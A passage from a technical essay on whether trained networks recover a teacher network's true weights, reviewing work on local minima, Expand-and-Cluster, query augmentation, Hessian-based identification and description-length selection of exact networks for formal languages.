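They do allow a rough upper limit on the distance. A distance cannot fall below zero, so the initial fall was at most about 0.000016. If that fall took up a tenth of the height of a run's rescaled curve, the whole curve covered at most 0.00016. Spread over 751 parameters, this would be a typical error of about 0.000006 in each. For most purposes, such a student would have recovered the teacher. The visible initial fall is also evidence against swapped neurons, because they would have caused a jump thousands of times larger, which would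 have flattened the fall on the rescaled curve.

The rebound may thus be real but too small to matter for interpretation. It is a reason to doubt that parameter error always falls when loss does, but weak evidence that training leads to a structurally different network.

### Noise and the amount of data

A student that starts with the teacher's exact parameters is at distance zero from the teacher, so that distance can only grow. With noisy labels, it should grow even if the estimation method works perfectly, because the parameters that best fit a noisy sample are almost never the true ones. The same is true of averaging repeated measurements of a length. If each measurement has noise of standard deviation σ, the average of n of them has a typical error of σ/√n. Doubling the noise doubles the error, but averaging can still recover the length because the error shrinks as n grows.

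Linear regression would also reproduce the changes in loss. With 751 parameters, 10,000 examples and a noise variance of 0.001, the best linear fit has an expected training loss of about 0.000925, lower than the true model's 0.001. Its average squared error relative to the noise-free outputs is about 0.000075, compared with zero for the true model. Training that starts from the true parameters therefore lowers the training loss and raises the test loss.

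Barth and von Petersenn add that the distance grew linearly during training, while the test loss seemed to grow only logarithmically. Flat directions would explain much of this difference, because noise slowly pushes the parameters along them for a long time while the outputs hardly change. A linear model with a wide range of singular values can behave in a similar way, so the pattern suggests poor stability and needs no explanation specific to neural networks.

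The nearly straight-line relationship between noise and distance has the same limitation. If estimation succeeds, the error should be proportional to the standard deviation of the noise, which gives a straight line on logarithmic axes. But the distances after 100 passes may also depend on when training stopped, particularly if the weights were still drifting in some directions.

A more informative experiment would vary the number of examples. If a change of length 1 in some direction alters the outputs by a typical amount q, the error in that direction should be about σ/(q√n), so four times as much data should halve it. Recovery would have failed if the error stopped shrinking well above zero. If the error shrank at the expected rate, recovery would work in principle, though it might need an impractical number of examples. For the cancelling pair with ε = 0.01 and a noise variance of 0.001,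 q is at most 0.000027. Determining output weights of size 100 to within about 1 would then take at least 1.4 million examples, and determining them to within 0.1 would take at least 140 million.

All the noisy runs that started at the teacher's weights used 10,000 examples, so they cannot show which of these outcomes would occur. The experiment would have to train each student to convergence, because a student that starts at the teacher's weights and stops early will stay close to them regardless of the data. It would also have to report the distances without rescaling them.

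## Whether training reaches the right weights

Ordinary training starts from random weights, so starting a student at its teacher's weights removes the difficulty that premise 4 is about. Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss from its starting point and can therefore end at a local minimum, where no small change to the weights reduces the loss even though better weights exist elsewhere.

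### How a neuron gets stuck

Suppose the inputs lie between −1 and 1, and a student's ReLU neuron switches on to the right of its kink. If training moves the kink to x = 1.2, the neuron is off for every example. Small changes to its weights no longer affect the output, so its gradient is zero and it never moves again. If training moves the kink to −1.2 instead, the neuron becomes linear, as described earlier. It still has a gradient, so its kink may return to the input range, depending partly on the sign of its outgoing weight. Sandbrink and colleagues call both kinds of neuron out of bounds.

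Sandbrink and colleagues analysed a student with one neuron, whose outgoing weight always takes its best value, on infinitely many Gaussian inputs. Every path they followed led to the teacher, but on some paths the neuron's kink moved far from the origin before returning. The kink could not move past all the inputs, because Gaussian inputs have no outer limit. With finite data and ordinary gradient flow, the kinks of neurons that started at a large angle to the teacher's neuron often moved past the last example and stayed there.

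No student whose outgoing weight started with the wrong sign ever succeeded in these one-neuron tests. The starting values made this inevitable. For a ReLU neuron with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weight a, gradient flow keeps

a² − ‖w‖² − b²

constant. These students started with a = −0.1, ‖w‖ = 0.1 and b = 0, so the constant was zero. The outgoing weight could therefore reach zero only if the incoming weights and bias vanished too, and a neuron with all its parameters at zero has no gradient. Its sign could never change. Other starting values, with smaller outgoing weights, would have allowed it to.

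A student with two neurons can fail even when both neurons are inside the data. Sandbrink and colleagues again assumed infinite data and ideal outgoing weights, and left out the biases, so the loss depended only on the directions of the two student neurons. When the teacher's outgoing weights had opposite signs, as in ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₁), they found local minima in which both student neurons align with the same teacher neuron and leave the other unmatched. Turning one student neuron far enough would bring the loss to zero, but every small turn raises it. Letting the biases vary slowly did not move these students out of the minima.

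The idealised loss had no such minima when the teacher's outgoing weights had the same sign. But with finite data and ordinary gradient flow, students of these teachers did slightly worse than students of teachers with opposite signs, which suggests that the students' neurons were leaving the data. The paper's main text reports that failures with finite data become more common as the angle between the teacher's neurons grows, but an appendix reports that they become less common.

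### Teachers that are easier or harder to learn

For larger networks, Sandbrink and colleagues compared three kinds of teacher:

- Maximally dissimilar teachers have neurons whose directions are as far apart as possible. Half the outgoing weights are 1 and half are −1.
- Standard teachers have incoming weights drawn from a normal distribution and no biases, as in much of the theoretical literature.
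- Minimally dissimilar teachers have neurons that all lie within 22.5 degrees of a common direction. Every outgoing weight is 1, and the biases are evenly spaced between −0.5 and 0.5.

Each student had the same number of neurons as its teacher and saw 10,000 Gaussian inputs. After following the gradient flow for up to two hours, the software spent up to two more hours on a second-order method, which also uses the curvature of the loss. A wide gap separated the successful runs, with losses below 10⁻¹⁸, from the rest. The success rates for ReLU networks, from 1,500 runs per entry unless stated, were:

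| Inputs | Neurons | Maximally dissimilar | Standard | Minimally dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 71.7% | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| 2 | 4 | 64.8% | 48.3% | 31.1% |
| 2 | 8 | 50.5% | 27.1% | 7.6% |
| 2 | 16 | 3.0% of 267 | 10.4% of 289 | 1.0% of 302 |
| 4 | 4 | 80.5% | 73.8% | 54.1% |
| 8 | 4 | 82.1% | 78.5% | 63.4% |
| 16 | 4 | 72.5% of 1,000 | 63.0% of 1,000 | 48.0% of 1,000 |

Wider teachers are harder to match, and more inputs generally make matching easier, at least up to eight. Results for the largest settings are uncertain because Sandbrink and colleagues excluded runs that produced no result in time. At 16 neurons, more than three quarters of the runs are missing, so the standard teachers' apparent lead there is unreliable. At 16 inputs, the true rate for maximally dissimilar teachers could be between 48% and 82%.

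Whether training succeeds also depends on the activation function. With two inputs and four neurons, tanh students matched 82% of maximally dissimilar teachers and 38% of minimally dissimilar ones. With softplus and eight neurons, the figures were 34% and zero, out of 1,500 runs each. Restarting training is reasonable when a few percent of runs succeed, but not when all 1,500 fail.

Sandbrink and colleagues also separated the effect of direction from that of sign by training students on teachers with diverse directions but equal signs, and on teachers with similar directions but mixed signs. Both kinds were only slightly easier than the minimally dissimilar teachers. Equal signs mostly drove neurons out of bounds, while mixed signs mostly produced local minima inside the data. Teachers with both diverse directions and mixed signs were the easiest.

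For a sparse teacher, these results could be good or bad news. Neurons that read different inputs are at right angles to one another, which should help. Neurons that read the same single input are parallel, and that allows some additional symmetries. For example,

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(1 − x) + 1

Both sides use two neurons, but renumbering or rescaling the neurons cannot turn one side into the other. A student of such a teacher could therefore reach zero loss with the wrong weights. The left side has five non-zero parameters and the right side has six, so an ℓ0 penalty would select the left side even if the teacher were the right side.

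#### Changing the learning rates

Sandbrink and colleagues tried training the outgoing weights faster and the inner biases more slowly, because neurons often go out of bounds before their outgoing weights have the right sign. This substantially raised the success rates for all three kinds of teacher, mainly because fewer neurons went out of bounds. The opposite change lowered the success rates. Switching to Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, did not help.

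The conserved quantity suggests one reason why this works. If the outgoing weight learns ten times as fast as the incoming weights, a² counts a tenth as much in the formula. A neuron that starts with a = −0.1 and ‖w‖ = 0.1 can still have incoming weights of size 0.095 when its outgoing weight reaches zero, so the outgoing weight can change sign and the neuron can keep learning.

### Families of local minima

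*Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (April 2026) analyses the minima inside the data in more detail. Its networks have one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, with no biases and every outgoing weight fixed at 1. It assumes unlimited Gaussian data and a teacher whose neurons have weight vectors at right angles to one another. Under these assumptions, the loss depends only on the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors and the angles between them, so a fairly small set of equations describes training exactly, whatever the input dimension.

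Failed runs end with losses near a few distinct values, each corresponding to a number of student neurons that point away from the teacher neurons they should match. The other neurons adjust their lengths and directions to offset the resulting error, and this removes the gradient that would otherwise turn the misdirected neurons around.

When the student had as many neurons as the teacher, 98.8% of 10,000 random starts reached the global minimum for 6 neurons, 66.4% for 10, 21.8% for 15 and 5.2% for 20. At a 5.2% success rate, at least one of fifty restarts would succeed about 93% of the time. But if the rate kept falling by the same factor as it did between 15 and 20 neurons, a teacher with 100 neurons would need more than 100 billion restarts on average.

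Extra neurons change this dramatically. For a teacher with 17 neurons, the outcomes were:

| Misdirected student neurons | 17 student neurons | 18 student neurons | 19 student neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

Adding one extra neuron eliminates the minima with a single misdirected neuron, but minima with two or more misdirected neurons remain. Some of these are new minima that involve the extra neuron, so they cannot be found by adding an idle neuron to a minimum of the smaller network. The 99.63% figure is uncertain because a second table in the same paper gives 77.50% for the same method and sizes, though both are far above 13%. When the outgoing weights could also change, the rate was 99.48%.

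### What extra neurons cost

An extra neuron can help because it adds directions in which the loss may fall, so a minimum of the smaller network may no longer be a minimum. For example, if two student neurons have aligned with the same teacher neuron, a third can move to the unmatched teacher neuron.

In *Expand-and-Cluster*, Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2024) measured the benefit of giving students more neurons than the teacher while keeping total compute equal. The teacher had 16 inputs and 4 hidden neurons. Only 2 of the 1,024 students with 4 neurons reproduced its function, compared with 72 of the 128 students with 32 neurons.

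The wide students succeed at finding the function, but their weights are harder to interpret. They can split a teacher neuron into duplicates or contain neurons that cancel, as described earlier. With ReLU, softplus and several other activation functions, they can also learn a neuron backwards. Since

ReLU(2x + 1) = ReLU(−2x − 1) + 2x + 1

a student can use the reversed neuron and let other neurons supply the linear part. Someone who inspected only the reversed neuron would conclude that it responds to low values of x, when the teacher's neuron responds to high ones.

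This drawback depends on the architecture. In the networks with outgoing weights fixed at 1, neurons cannot cancel each other because all their outputs are nonnegative. If the teacher's neurons are at right angles, every active neuron in a perfect student must therefore be a full or scaled-down copy of a teacher neuron, and merging parallel neurons recovers the teacher. Most networks allow negative outgoing weights, so merging parallel neurons is not enough.

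A sparsity penalty could in principle select the smallest of the perfect solutions. But applying it during training also changes the student's gradient, and may remove neurons before they have helped the student reach such a solution. The alternative is to train wide students without a penalty and simplify them afterwards.

### Expand-and-Cluster

Martinelli and colleagues base such a procedure on the observation that teacher neurons should appear in every successful student, while redundant neurons should differ from one student to the next. For example, two students of the teacher 3·tanh(2x + 1) might have only the incoming weight 2 in common. One might split the teacher neuron into two neurons with that weight and also contain a cancelling pair with incoming weight 7, while the other might have a single neuron with that weight and a cancelling pair with incoming weight −4.

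The procedure has the following steps:

1. Train students of increasing width for a short time, to find a width at which the loss gets close to zero.
2. Train several students of that width, typically 10 to 20, from different random starts, until their loss is as low as possible.
3. Pool the first-layer neurons of all the students and group those with similar incoming weights. If the activation function allows sign flips or reversed neurons, first give all the weight vectors a consistent sign. For ReLU, compare only their directions.
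4. Discard groups that are too small, because their neurons do not recur across students. Also discard groups whose members point in different directions. These are often neurons with incoming weights near zero, which are close together only because they are all short.
5. Replace each remaining group with one neuron, taken from the student with the lowest loss. If that student has duplicates, add up their outgoing weights.
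6. Fine-tune the smaller network on the same data.

For reversed neurons, a linear regression supplies the missing linear part. In a deeper network, the procedure recovers one layer, feeds that layer's outputs to a new set of students and repeats the steps for the next layer. Training new students is necessary because later layers match the teacher's only at extremely low losses.

#### How much it recovered

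The main test used 150 teachers with one hidden layer of 2, 4 or 8 neurons and between 2 and 32 inputs. Before scaling, each incoming weight was −1, 0 or 1, which made many of them exactly zero. The teachers used an activation function chosen to have no sign or scaling symmetry. With students four times as wide as the teachers, the procedure recovered 118 of the 150, with a final typical error of at most 10⁻¹⁴. The number of neurons was also exactly right in 111 of these cases and at most four too high in the other seven.

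Most failures involved teachers with many neurons per input, which agrees with the results of Sandbrink and colleagues. These students were not necessarily at local minima. For one teacher with 8 neurons and 2 inputs, the loss was still falling slowly after more than a day.

Martinelli and colleagues then used teachers trained to classify images. For a teacher with 256 neurons trained on MNIST, the recovered network had 0.8% too many neurons, and the average mismatch in incoming weights corresponded to an angle of about 1.2 degrees. For a ReLU teacher trained on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, the recovered network had 92% too many neurons. The average mismatch can also be small even when a neuron is missing. For a softplus teacher with 64 neurons, one teacher neuron was about 71 degrees from its nearest counterpart.

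These comparisons left out some weights. Pixels in the corners of MNIST images have the same value in almost every image, so the students' weights for them hardly moved from their random starting values. Martinelli and colleagues therefore used only informative pixels. This is sensible for clustering, but it means the procedure recovered only the teacher weights that could be inferred from the images.

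Martinelli and colleagues also compared the procedure with three pruning methods, including one that uses a penalty to push whole neurons to zero. All had the same computing budget, and the teacher was a tanh network with 128 neurons. None of the three pruning methods produced both a low error and a network of the right size. Martinelli and colleagues suggest that gradual pruning brings back the local minima that the extra neurons had removed. The comparison shows that removing parameters from a good wide student can fail to recover the teacher, but it covers only one teacher and a limited range of settings, so it does not rule out sparsity penalties in general.

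### When the training images are not enough

Expand-and-Cluster needs only a dataset labelled by the teacher. In *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries*, Beiser, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) examined the case where that dataset is too uninformative and the researcher may query the teacher, which means obtaining its labels for new inputs.

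The first teacher had 512 neurons and was trained on the 60,000 MNIST images. Students trained on its outputs for the same images reached a mean squared error of about 0.0001, but the recovered weights were mostly wrong, with an average cosine distance of 0.715 (0 means two vectors have the same direction, and 1 means they are at right angles). The students' error was about 5 on pictures of clothing from the FashionMNIST dataset, so they had matched the teacher only on images that resembled handwritten digits.

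Beiser and colleagues suspect that 60,000 images are too few to determine the teacher's roughly 407,000 parameters. However, the teacher gives ten output numbers for each image, or 600,000 in total. The students were four times as wide and had about 1.63 million parameters, so they had plenty of freedom to fit those numbers in other ways. But having more parameters than output numbers does not by itself rule out recovery, because the earlier study recovered a teacher with 256 neurons from the same 60,000 images using students with about 814,000 parameters.

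The choice of new images turned out to be decisive. Beiser and colleagues tripled the dataset to 180,000 in several ways:

| Images sent to the teacher | Average cosine distance | Largest cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| Original 60,000 only | 0.715 | 0.903 |
| With random rotations | 0.0175 | 0.870 |
| With noise that either brightens or darkens a whole image | 0.000000025 | 0.00000033 |

Rotations recovered most neurons but missed at least one badly. Adding noise between −1 and 1 to each pixel independently also failed. A neuron adds up contributions from 784 pixels, and noise of mixed sign tends to cancel in that sum. Noise worked when it was between 0 and 1 for every pixel of an image, or between −1 and 0 for every pixel. On average this shifts a neuron's total by half the sum of its weights, up or down. The neuron then passes through the curved part of its activation function more often,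 and the outputs carry more information about its weights.

In another test, the teachers learned from only 5,000 images. Without new queries, Beiser and colleagues recovered teachers with up to 32 neurons. The one-sided noise raised this limit to 256, and combining it with images made from nine patches of different digits raised it to 512. The researchers describe this as recovering networks with up to 100 times more parameters than training examples. For the 512-neuron teacher, the ratio is about 81. This ratio counts the images the teacher learned from, not the 180,000 queries its students learned from.

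### Weights from second derivatives

A researcher who can measure how the teacher's output curves around a point can avoid training the incoming weights altogether. Fornasier, Klock and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient identification of wide shallow neural networks with biases*, consider teachers of the form

f(x) = g(w₁·x + τ₁) + … + g(wₘ·x + τₘ)

with D inputs, m neurons, weight vectors of length 1, biases τ and a smooth activation function g, such as tanh. All outgoing weights are 1.

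The Hessian of f at a point is the D × D table of its second derivatives. For a single neuron, it is g″(w·x + τ) times the table of products wᵢwⱼ. If w = (0.6, 0.8) and g″ is 0.5, the Hessian has rows (0.18, 0.24) and (0.24, 0.32). These entries determine the ratio of the two weights and, because w has length 1, they determine w except for its overall sign.

With m neurons, each Hessian is a mixture of m such tables, in proportions that change from point to point. The method separates them as follows:

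1. Estimate the Hessian at many random points and find the m-dimensional space that contains all these mixtures.
2. Start from a random vector u of length 1 and adjust it until its own table of products uᵢuⱼ lies as nearly as possible in that space. The best vectors are the teacher's weight vectors and their negatives. Repeat from new random starts until all m have appeared.
3. Measure second and third derivatives at x = 0 along each recovered direction. These give the sign of each weight vector and a first estimate of each bias.
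4. Refine the biases by gradient descent on labelled examples.

Gradient descent thus has only one job, which is to improve biases that are already nearly right. Fornasier and colleagues prove that the method recovers all the parameters with high probability if D is large enough, m is at least D, and

C·m·log²m ≤ D²

where C is a constant that depends on the activation function and the range of the biases. For tanh, the biases must lie between about −0.6 and 0.6. The method also needs to know m in advance. With D = 50, the condition would allow about 112 neurons if C were 1. In experiments, the method recovered 1,000 neurons with 50 inputs in less than five minutes. No method that uses only second derivatives can go much beyond 1,225 neurons in that case, because the tables of products then fill the whole space of symmetric tables and no longer stand out from other candidates.

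Ordinary training did much worse on the same problem. Fornasier and colleagues gave student networks of the right size 5mD²/2 examples, or 6.25 million for the largest network, which has only 51,000 unknown weights and biases. Stochastic gradient descent found the parameters only when there were few neurons. For the largest network, it failed even with 50 minutes of training and several learning rates. A lack of data therefore does not explain such failures.

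The theorem assumes weight vectors with random directions, which have no entries that are exactly zero and are nearly perpendicular when D is large. The weight vectors of a sparse teacher can be much further from perpendicular. For example, if two neurons each have two inputs with equal weights and share one of those inputs, their weight vectors have a cosine of 0.5, compared with a typical 0.14 for random directions in 50 dimensions. The method might still work on such teachers, but the theorem does not prove that it does.

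### What would work with only a dataset

The successes described so far rely on three kinds of access to the teacher. With a fixed dataset, the researcher has the teacher's outputs for inputs that someone else chose. With free queries, the researcher can choose the inputs. With derivatives, the researcher also knows how the output changes around each input. Ordinary training provides only a dataset, and its targets are usually noisy or just class labels.

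Training the outgoing weights faster and adding extra neurons change only the student, so neither requires additional access to the teacher. Both make low loss easier to reach, but they don't supply information missing from the data. The hard-thresholding experiments described earlier also used fixed datasets, and their best result suggests that recovery from random sparse teachers is possible when data are plentiful.

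Clustering several students also works with a fixed dataset, but the tests of Expand-and-Cluster gave the students unusually good targets. For the classifiers, the targets were the teacher's precise outputs before conversion to probabilities. Martinelli and colleagues state that the most probable class alone would not be enough. With noisy targets, a wide student that reaches nearly zero training loss has also fitted the noise, and its neurons may no longer match those of other students.

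Barth and von Petersenn's experiment with the 72-parameter teacher would be a natural test. They trained ten students at each penalty, and none has the right architecture. Pooling the neurons of the ten students at each penalty would still show whether some neurons recur and match the teacher's. This might well fail with only 300 noisy examples, but a failure would be informative if the same procedure succeeded on noise-free labels.

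Neurons that recur in every student are not necessarily correct. In the earlier example with only positive inputs, every student may learn the same wrong linear unit. Their agreement would then come from their shared data and training method.

The augmented queries cannot be used with a fixed dataset, because the right target for an artificially brightened image has to come from the teacher. But scientists who can run new experiments may be able to choose conditions that make the suspected mechanism vary more, just as the one-sided noise made the teacher's neurons vary more.

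Derivatives are even harder to obtain. Someone with free queries can approximate them by comparing outputs at nearby points, but this magnifies noise. Fornasier and colleagues used points 0.01 apart. If each output had independent noise of only 0.001, the usual formula for a second derivative would have a typical error of about 24, while the second derivative of tanh never exceeds 0.77. Larger spacings would reduce this error but average the curvature over a wider interval.

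Derivatives can be estimated from a fixed dataset in some cases. Fornasier and colleagues point out that random examples, even with some noise, can replace chosen queries in the search for the weight directions if the inputs have a suitable distribution. For a single standard Gaussian input, for example, the average of f(x)·(x² − 1) equals the average second derivative of f. If f(x) = x², both are 2. If the outputs of f lie between −1 and 1, about 20,000 examples would estimate this average to within roughly 0.01. But one average gives only one mixture of the neurons, and the method needs at least m different mixtures.

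The formula also depends on knowing the distribution of the inputs. An experimenter who generates Gaussian inputs knows it exactly, but for photographs or text another model would have to estimate it, and that model's errors would affect the recovered weights. Fornasier and colleagues' method is therefore most promising for data from designed experiments. For most other datasets, the realistic methods are still those that train students on the available examples.

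## Data generated by a rule and not by a network

In the experiments described so far, a network always labelled the data, so there was a set of weights to find. Premise 5 concerns data that came from something other than a network, where it is less clear what the ground-truth parameters would be.

### What there is to recover

When a planted network generates the data, the ground-truth parameters are its weights and biases, up to symmetries. Suppose instead that a short program writes strings such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. It starts with one a, repeatedly adds another with probability 0.7 or stops with probability 0.3, and then writes as many b's as there are a's. This rule has one parameter, 0.3, and no weights. Many networks could predict its strings perfectly, with different numbers of neurons and different activation functions, and no symmetry would connect them all.

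For such data, recovery can mean that a network's predictions are exactly right for every string the rule can produce, including strings much longer than any in the training set. It can also mean that a person can find the 0.3 in the network. Neither kind of recovery requires particular weights. One could single out the shortest network that implements the rule, but its length depends on the notation. The classical theory of description length doesn't settle which network to choose, because it assumes that each probability distribution corresponds to only one parameter setting. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) points out that this is false for neural networks.

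Nobody knows the rule that generated most photographs and texts, and there may be no short one. Researchers can still check a model against what they do know, such as a physical law that the data obey. They could also define the ground truth as the model that gives the shortest description of the data, but that model may change as more data are added.

### The price of a weight

The minimum description length principle selects the hypothesis H with the smallest value of

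|H| + |D:H|

Here |H| is the number of bits needed to write down the network, and |D:H| is the number needed to write down the data using the network's predictions. A symbol that the network predicts with probability p takes −log₂p bits, so a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and a probability of 1/8 takes three. The total over all symbols is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting symbols. The only addition to ordinary training is the penalty |H|.

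*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) encodes each weight as a sign, a numerator and a denominator. A whole number with L binary digits takes 2L + 1 bits: L ones, a zero as a separator, then the digits. The number 5, which is 101 in binary, becomes 1110101. A weight of 0.1 is 1/10 and takes 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 bits. A weight of 0.02234 is 1117/50,000 and takes 1 + 23 + 33 = 57 bits. An ℓ1 penalty would be smaller for the second weight, which is less than a quarter the size of the first, and the ℓ0 count would be the same for both.

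Counting digits matters because a single weight with enough digits could store an entire training set. A network with such a weight could have a very low ℓ0 count, but its description length would be high.

The code involves arbitrary choices. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021) encodes weights in the same way and assigns 0 bits to a linear unit, 4 bits to a ReLU and 8 bits to a step function. The code can also assign different lengths to equivalent networks. For example, the three numbers in 4·ReLU(3x + 6) take 31 bits, while those in 12·ReLU(x + 2) take 29.

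### Exact networks for six languages

A formal language is a set of strings that follow a fixed rule. Abudy and colleagues used six:

- aⁿbⁿ, which has n a's followed by n b's;
- aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which adds n c's;
- Dyck-1, the well-matched parentheses, such as (())();
- Dyck-2, which has both parentheses and square brackets;
- nested sums, such as ((1+1)+1);
- a toy version of English, with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep".

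Each language has a "golden" network that gives the next symbol its correct probability at every step. Some were built by hand, and others came from earlier searches. The networks are recurrent, so they read one symbol at a time and can carry values to the next step. For example, a network for aⁿbⁿ can keep a running count of the a's not yet matched by a b.

A genetic algorithm then searched for networks with better scores on 500 training strings. It changes networks at random and tends to keep the versions that score well. In the main experiment, it could change the architecture as well as the weights. The score was the loss on the data, either alone or with one added term: |H|, an ℓ1 penalty, or a penalty on squared weights (ℓ2). When the loss was used alone, |H| could be at most three times that of the golden network.

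The last four columns of the table show how much more each selected network's predictions cost on test strings than the true probabilities would.

| Language | Golden network, bits | Network selected by description length, bits | Description length | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 139 | 139 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 241 | 241 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
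| Dyck-1 | 113 | 113 | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Dyck-2 | 579 | 327 | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Nested sums | 967 | 431 | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| Toy English | 870 | 414 | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

With ℓ1, ℓ2 or no penalty, every selected network fitted the training strings better than the golden network did and the test strings worse. In 16 of these 18 cases, the network also gave a correct symbol zero probability, which makes the true loss infinite. To keep the loss finite, Abudy and colleagues replaced such zeros with 10⁻¹⁰, so each of these errors adds about 33 bits.

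In a second experiment, the algorithm could change only the weights and biases. The gaps for ℓ1 and ℓ2 were at most 1.2% for aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and Dyck-1, but reached 12.7% and 39.3% for toy English. The gap for description length never exceeded 0.8%. Description length therefore had only a small advantage for languages that need only counting, at least by this measure.

#### Did the golden networks survive?

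Abudy and colleagues put a copy of the golden network into the starting population, so the experiment tests whether the search keeps a correct solution under a given objective, not whether it would find one. This is still useful, because a network that replaces the golden one shows directly what kind of solution scores better on that objective. However, they used only one random seed.

For aⁿbⁿ, minimizing description length selected a network that was as short as the golden one but encoded the training strings in 1,529.39 bits instead of 1,531.77. The golden network's score implies that the 500 strings contained 1,289 decisions to add another a. A network that stops with probability 2/7 (about 0.286) would need exactly 1,529.39 bits to encode such a sample. The search apparently kept the counting mechanism but moved the rule's one parameter from 0.3 towards the sample frequency of 0.279.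 This is an ordinary sampling error for 500 strings, and more data should reduce it.

Dyck-2 is more of a problem because minimizing description length led to an approximation instead of an exact solution. To know which closing symbol may come next, a network has to remember the order of the open parentheses and brackets, which requires a stack. The selected network is 252 bits shorter than the exact, hand-built one and needs only about 9 more bits to encode the training data, so its total description length is much shorter. But its predictions for test strings are 2% worse than optimal.

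When the search could change only the weights, it found a network of 490 bits that had no gap and was shorter than the hand-built one. It was still 163 bits longer than the approximation. Judging by the two networks' losses on the training and test strings, the exact network would need somewhere between 3,500 and 9,300 training strings to achieve the better total. More data would help here for the same reason as with an ℓ0 penalty on a summed loss.

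The other two large networks also changed. The selected network for toy English gives zero probability to some correct symbols, so its true gap is infinite, not 2%. The one for nested sums scores better than the true probabilities on the test set, which is possible only because the test set leaves out long expressions. This network must therefore also differ from the rule. Abudy and colleagues conclude that description length selects perfect solutions over approximations. Their results support this for the three simplest languages, apart from small errors in the probabilities, but not for the others when the architecture could change.

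### Whether the objective or the search is at fault

Networks trained by gradient descent usually fail on strings much longer than those in their training data. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024), Lan, Chemla and Katzir argue that the training objective causes this failure, not the search. If an objective scores a wrong network better than an exact one, a more thorough search is more likely to end at the wrong network.

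They tested this on aⁿbⁿ with an LSTM, a recurrent network whose gates control what enters, stays in and leaves its memory. They first trained 3,360 configurations in the usual way. The best handled every string up to n = 72, although the largest n in the training set was 21. At n = 73 it began to accept strings with one b too few. Under the rule, only about one string in 200 billion has an n of 73 or more, so this error hardly affects the average loss.

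Lan, Chemla and Katzir also built an exact LSTM by hand. Its memory holds the number of a's minus the number of b's, and a forget gate multiplies this count at every step. The gate has to be almost exactly 1, but it is a sigmoid, a smooth curve that approaches 1 only for very large inputs. They used an input of 127. A penalty on the size of weights can make the network inexact by shrinking this input. If it fell to 5, the gate would be 0.9933, and a stored count would fall to 61% of its original value after 73 steps.

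The numerical comparison is less decisive. The smallest ℓ1 multiplier they tried was 0.1, at which the exact network's loss was about 250 and the trained network's about 17. Both had a cross-entropy of only 0.358, so the penalty almost entirely determined which network had the lower loss. Among networks close to the exact one, the one with the lowest loss still had 100% accuracy on test strings when the multiplier was 0.1, but zero accuracy when it was 1. A much smaller multiplier might do little harm, but it would also do less to prevent overfitting.

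When Lan, Chemla and Katzir used description length instead, the exact network had the lowest score among 2,601 networks on a grid around it. This was almost certain, because the neighbours came from adding random amounts to simple weights. The weight 127 takes 19 bits to encode, but 127.03 takes 45. A wrong network whose weights are small whole numbers would probably also have the lowest score among its neighbours. Lan, Chemla and Katzir acknowledge that a worse-performing network elsewhere might have a shorter description, but consider this unlikely. The Dyck-2 result is an example, though with a different kind of recurrent network.

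Abudy and colleagues also ran gradient descent from golden weights for the three counting languages. They could not include the description length in this comparison, because it jumps whenever a fraction changes and so has no useful gradient. The gap on Dyck-1 rose from 0.8% to 5.0% with an ℓ1 penalty, to 4.4% with ℓ2, and to 1.0% with no penalty. The approximate code length of the Dyck-1 weights rose from 148 bits to about 5,000 in all three runs. Most of this increase may not reflect a change in mechanism, because even a tiny step can turn a simple fraction into a long one.

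These experiments give good reasons not to rely on ℓ1 or ℓ2 penalties to preserve an exact rule, but they do not show that searches with a better objective would succeed.

### Finding the rule from a random start

Lan, Geyer and colleagues did test discovery, using a genetic algorithm that started from 125,000 random networks without hidden units and minimised description length for 25,000 generations. From 500 strings, it found networks for aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and two languages that involve simple arithmetic. From 400 examples, it found a network that adds binary numbers of any length.

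These networks are small enough to check by hand. In the network for aⁿbⁿ, a single hidden unit counts up by 1 for each a and down by 1 for each b. During the run of a's, the output for another a is 7/3 and the output for a b is 1. Dividing each output by their sum gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, so a reader can recover the rule's parameter from the network. Lan, Geyer and colleagues traced the values through a string of arbitrary length and proved that every probability is correct to within one millionth.

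The mechanism can still differ from the one a person would expect. In the language aⁿbᵐcⁿ⁺ᵐ, the number of c's equals the number of a's and b's combined. The obvious method uses separate counters, but the selected network is correct with only one, which treats a's and b's alike.

The network for Dyck-1 captured only part of the rule. It never allows a closing parenthesis when none is open, and never ends a string while one is. But the true probability of opening another parenthesis is always 0.3, while the network's falls from 0.33 with one open to 0.18 with five. Similarly, support recovery can identify which parameters are nonzero without getting their values right.

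On Dyck-2 the search failed to find a network with a stack, despite twice as many networks and 20,000 training strings. The best network it found had a total description length of 148,497 bits, while a hand-built network with a stack had 147,804 and so scored better on the objective. With 500 strings, there had been too little data for an exact network to score best. Lan, Geyer and colleagues suggest that the search failed on the larger set because a stack may be useful only when complete, leaving no gradual improvements to follow.

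#### Description length with gradients

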